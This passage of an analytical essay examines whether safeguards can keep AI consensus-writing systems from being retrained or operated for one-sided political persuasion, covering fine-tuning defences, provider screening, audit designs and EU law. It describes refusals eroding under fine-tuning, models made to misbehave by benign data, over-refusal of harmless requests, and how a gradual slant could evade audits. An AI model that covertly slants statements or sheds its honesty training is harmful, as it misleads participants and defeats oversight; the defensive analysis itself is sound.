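Filtering probably wouldn't work for persuasion. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it suits precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and not propensities such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. They also tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and these didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They didn't test persuasion, but it looks much more like a propensity than a body of facts. People argue in newspapers, court rulings, advertisements and letters to their families, and a filter that removed all of this would ruin the model. A consensus model also has to understand arguments to combine them.

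Most of these defences protect refusals, but models rarely refuse to argue for a policy. A developer would first have to train the consensus model to refuse to write one-sided political arguments, which would also stop it from helping participants state their case clearly. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a refusal would survive retraining, and the results for ordinary refusals give little reason to expect that it would.

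### Adding safety examples to later training

A developer who fine-tunes a model for a good purpose can try to preserve its earlier behaviour by mixing safety examples into the new training data. Training then minimises

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, each $L$ measures how poorly the model reproduces one of the two sets of examples, and $\lambda$ sets how much the safety examples count.

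Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyse when this works. Safety is easier to preserve when the added examples resemble the model's original safety data, which outsiders often don't have. They also prove an upper limit on how much performance on the new task can suffer:

$$G_{\text{task}}\le\lambda\sum_{x}q(x)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mu_{\text{safe}}(x)\,\|\,\mu_{\text{task}}(x)\big)$$

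The sum covers only requests $x$ that could appear in both datasets. $q(x)$ is how often a request occurs in the safety data, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the answers in the two datasets differ. If the datasets have no requests in common, the sum is zero and the model can in principle learn both.

A developer training a model to write compromises about food taxes can add examples of refusing to help with crimes with little effect on the quality of the compromises. Safety examples that discourage one-sided persuasion, however, conflict directly with a sponsor's training data. If the safety examples teach the model to present both sides of the debate over a congestion charge, and the sponsor's data teach it to present only one, the two datasets contain opposite answers to the same request. The sponsor would then leave the safety examples out. Adding them can help someone who wants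 to keep a model honest, but it can't prevent others from retraining the model without them.

Chen and colleagues tested their theory on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using general instructions as a stand-in for safety data. They found support for the effect of similarity but didn't directly test refusals or honesty. Tests with actual safety data have had mixed results. *GR-SAP* (2026) reports that safety was retained when synthetic safety examples made up a tenth of the training data. Its method also included many difficult cases, most of which a random sample would have missed.

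By contrast, *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes a problem that adding between 500 and 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably fix, even when these outnumbered the other examples four to one. Training on examples that were all acceptable in a research setting had made four models behave badly in a setting where privacy mattered. A consensus model could have a similar problem if it learned to smooth over disagreements in group statements and then did the same when asked for facts. General safety examples might not correct that habit, so a developer would need examples of honest answers to political questions in particular.

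*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that adding too many safety examples made models reject harmless requests. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) warns of the same problem and finds that the loss of safety depends on the order in which a model learns new tasks. That order could matter for a commercial chatbot trained first to find consensus and later to do something else. A developer can't rely on a safety test done before the last round of training.

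Other methods restrict how the parameters change and leave the data as it is. Guo and colleagues tried ASAM, which steers training toward solutions that small parameter changes don't easily disrupt. It reduced the early loss of refusals, but the protection weakened with more harmless fine-tuning data. Chen and colleagues studied a stricter method that keeps the parameters close to their original values. It preserved the earlier behaviour well, but the model learned less of the new task.

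### Screening by fine-tuning services

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers has more control, because the weights never leave its computers. It can inspect the training data, limit the training, test the result, and withdraw the model later. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences which act during or after fine-tuning depend on this kind of central control. These defences therefore cannot stop someone who has a private copy of the weights.

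Companies seem to screen training data for political persuasion inconsistently. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's campaign statements but let Hackenburg and colleagues train their predictor of belief change on political conversations. The public accounts don't explain the difference. If the service screens mainly for election content, it will miss a predictor of belief change about policies rather than candidates, even though such a predictor is at least as useful to a sponsor.

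Hossain and colleagues also note that people can create harmful training data that gets past a service's moderation. A sponsor may not need to disguise its training data, since truthful, harmless arguments like those Chang and colleagues used would pass moderation anyway.

Testing the finished model would probably work better than inspecting the data. Before letting a customer use a retrained model, the company could ask it factual questions with and without pressure, and check whether it still gives several sides of a disputed question when nobody has asked it to argue for one. These tests already exist in research. They would catch a model that had become less honest in general, but not one that misleads people by selecting true facts.

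### Usage policies

Companies also restrict how customers may use unmodified models. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic dropped a similarly broad ban in its September 2025 policy, which allows legitimate political discussion but forbids deceiving voters, disrupting democratic processes, and targeting voters for campaigns.

Paid advocacy for a congestion charge could count as lobbying under OpenAI's rule even if it were entirely fair. Under Anthropic's rule, an honest argument for the charge addressed to everyone would probably be acceptable, but misleading or individually targeted messages to voters would not. Anthropic's approach fits the concern better, but it is harder to enforce because the company has to judge whether a text deceives.

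A usage policy lets the company close an account, but it doesn't make the model decline a request. A request for one paragraph in favour of a congestion charge looks much the same from a student as from a lobbyist, so the company would need to notice a pattern, such as thousands of similar requests that each include a different person's opinions. An honest consensus system also sends large numbers of political opinions, so the instructions in the requests are better evidence of misuse than the volume. For every political request, the company could add its own instruction to be truthful, but this would probably restrain a model less on policy questions than it did on conspiracy theories.

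All of these measures work only while the customer stays with the provider. Someone who loses access can switch to a less strict provider or run an open-weight model.

### Protections inside a deliberation

A deliberation's rules can restrain the operator, as long as participants or outsiders can check that the operator follows them. The simplest rule is to show everyone the same statement, as the Habermas Machine already does. But a shared statement can still favor the operator's position.

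Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the reward model's prediction of how they would rank the candidate statements, and letting them correct it. They also suggest that the system ask a clarifying question when its estimate of someone's preferences is uncertain. Both would help catch a system that misrepresents people's views to favour a particular statement. They would also give the operator a more accurate profile of each person, so a platform that adopts them has more reason to delete the data afterwards.

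Checking a statement gets harder as the group grows. Nobody can easily tell whether a paragraph fairly combines 1,000 opinions, or whether the model has invented some of them. Tessler and colleagues propose dividing the work into stages. In their example, 1,000 residents form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system writes a statement for each table. It then combines those statements in groups of ten, and combines the ten results into a final statement. That makes 111 statements, each based on only ten inputs. If the platform publishes all of them, residents can follow what happened to their own table's view.

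This would expose an operator who slanted only the final statement, because that statement would differ from the ten beneath it. A gradual slant would be harder to spot. If the system added the same small slant at each of the three levels, each comparison would show only about a third of the total. Auditors could look for this by measuring each statement's position relative to its inputs, much as the original team did when it tested the Habermas Machine for bias.

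A platform could publish its instructions to the model, all the candidate statements and the predicted rankings, with participants' identities removed. Anyone could then recount the simulated election and detect a false count. A recount can't show whether the model that wrote the statements produced a slanted set, but an auditor could check by giving the participants' opinions to an independent model and seeing whether its statements lean the same way.

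Human facilitators can also help. In one design that Tessler and colleagues describe, the system only drafts a statement, and a facilitator edits it before participants see it. They also consider AI assistants that inform participants or help them express their views before the group meets, but warn that one-to-one coaching builds rapport and so increases the risk of manipulation. Such an assistant would let the system address each participant privately, which a shared statement prevents. A platform that offers one should at least publish the assistant's instructions and let auditors read a sample of the conversations.

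These rules offer no protection once an operator or a thief has copied the model elsewhere. Tessler and colleagues do not settle who should train and run such a system or how to keep it secure.

### What EU law covers

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. But it covers only systems that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

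A consensus system with a hidden instruction to favour one side might well count as deceptive under the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI, but the harm the ban requires is much harder to establish if the system only makes people slightly more favourable to a congestion charge. A covert system that pushed people into ruinous financial decisions would probably be illegal. The European Commission's guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the ban, so an openly partisan chatbot that argues honestly is almost certainly legal under it.

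The Act also classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. A persuasion model for a referendum on the congestion charge would qualify, but one aimed at a council's ordinary consultation might not. From December 2027, providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight.

Companies that provide general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Someone who modifies another company's model can become subject to these duties for the modification, but under the Commission's guidelines this normally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

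Retraining for persuasion falls far below that threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Fine-tuning all of the model's parameters takes roughly the same computing power per token, so a modifier would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Fine-tuning on 10,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens each would use 20 million tokens, or 1/250,000 of that amount. Even a modifier who crossed the threshold would mainly have to document the model, and that duty doesn't require the model to be honest or forbid anyone to make it persuasive.

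The rules on political advertising fit targeted persuasion better. A separate EU regulation, which has applied in full since October 2025, covers paid or organised messages meant to influence a vote or a legislative or regulatory process. Messages about the congestion charge would qualify even without a referendum. Each advertisement must carry a label that identifies the sponsor and discloses any targeting. Online, advertisers may target people only with data collected directly from them, and only if they have explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. The regulation also forbids profiling based on sensitive data, including political opinions.

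A sponsor couldn't lawfully use the opinions from a consensus session to target online political advertisements in the EU, even if participants had agreed to it. It could still send one labelled, untargeted message to everyone, and would lose little persuasive effect, since tailoring adds little to a good general message. It is less clear whether a slanted statement inside a deliberation counts as an advertisement. A regulator could argue that it does if a party or a paid campaign had arranged the slant, but would first have to discover the arrangement.
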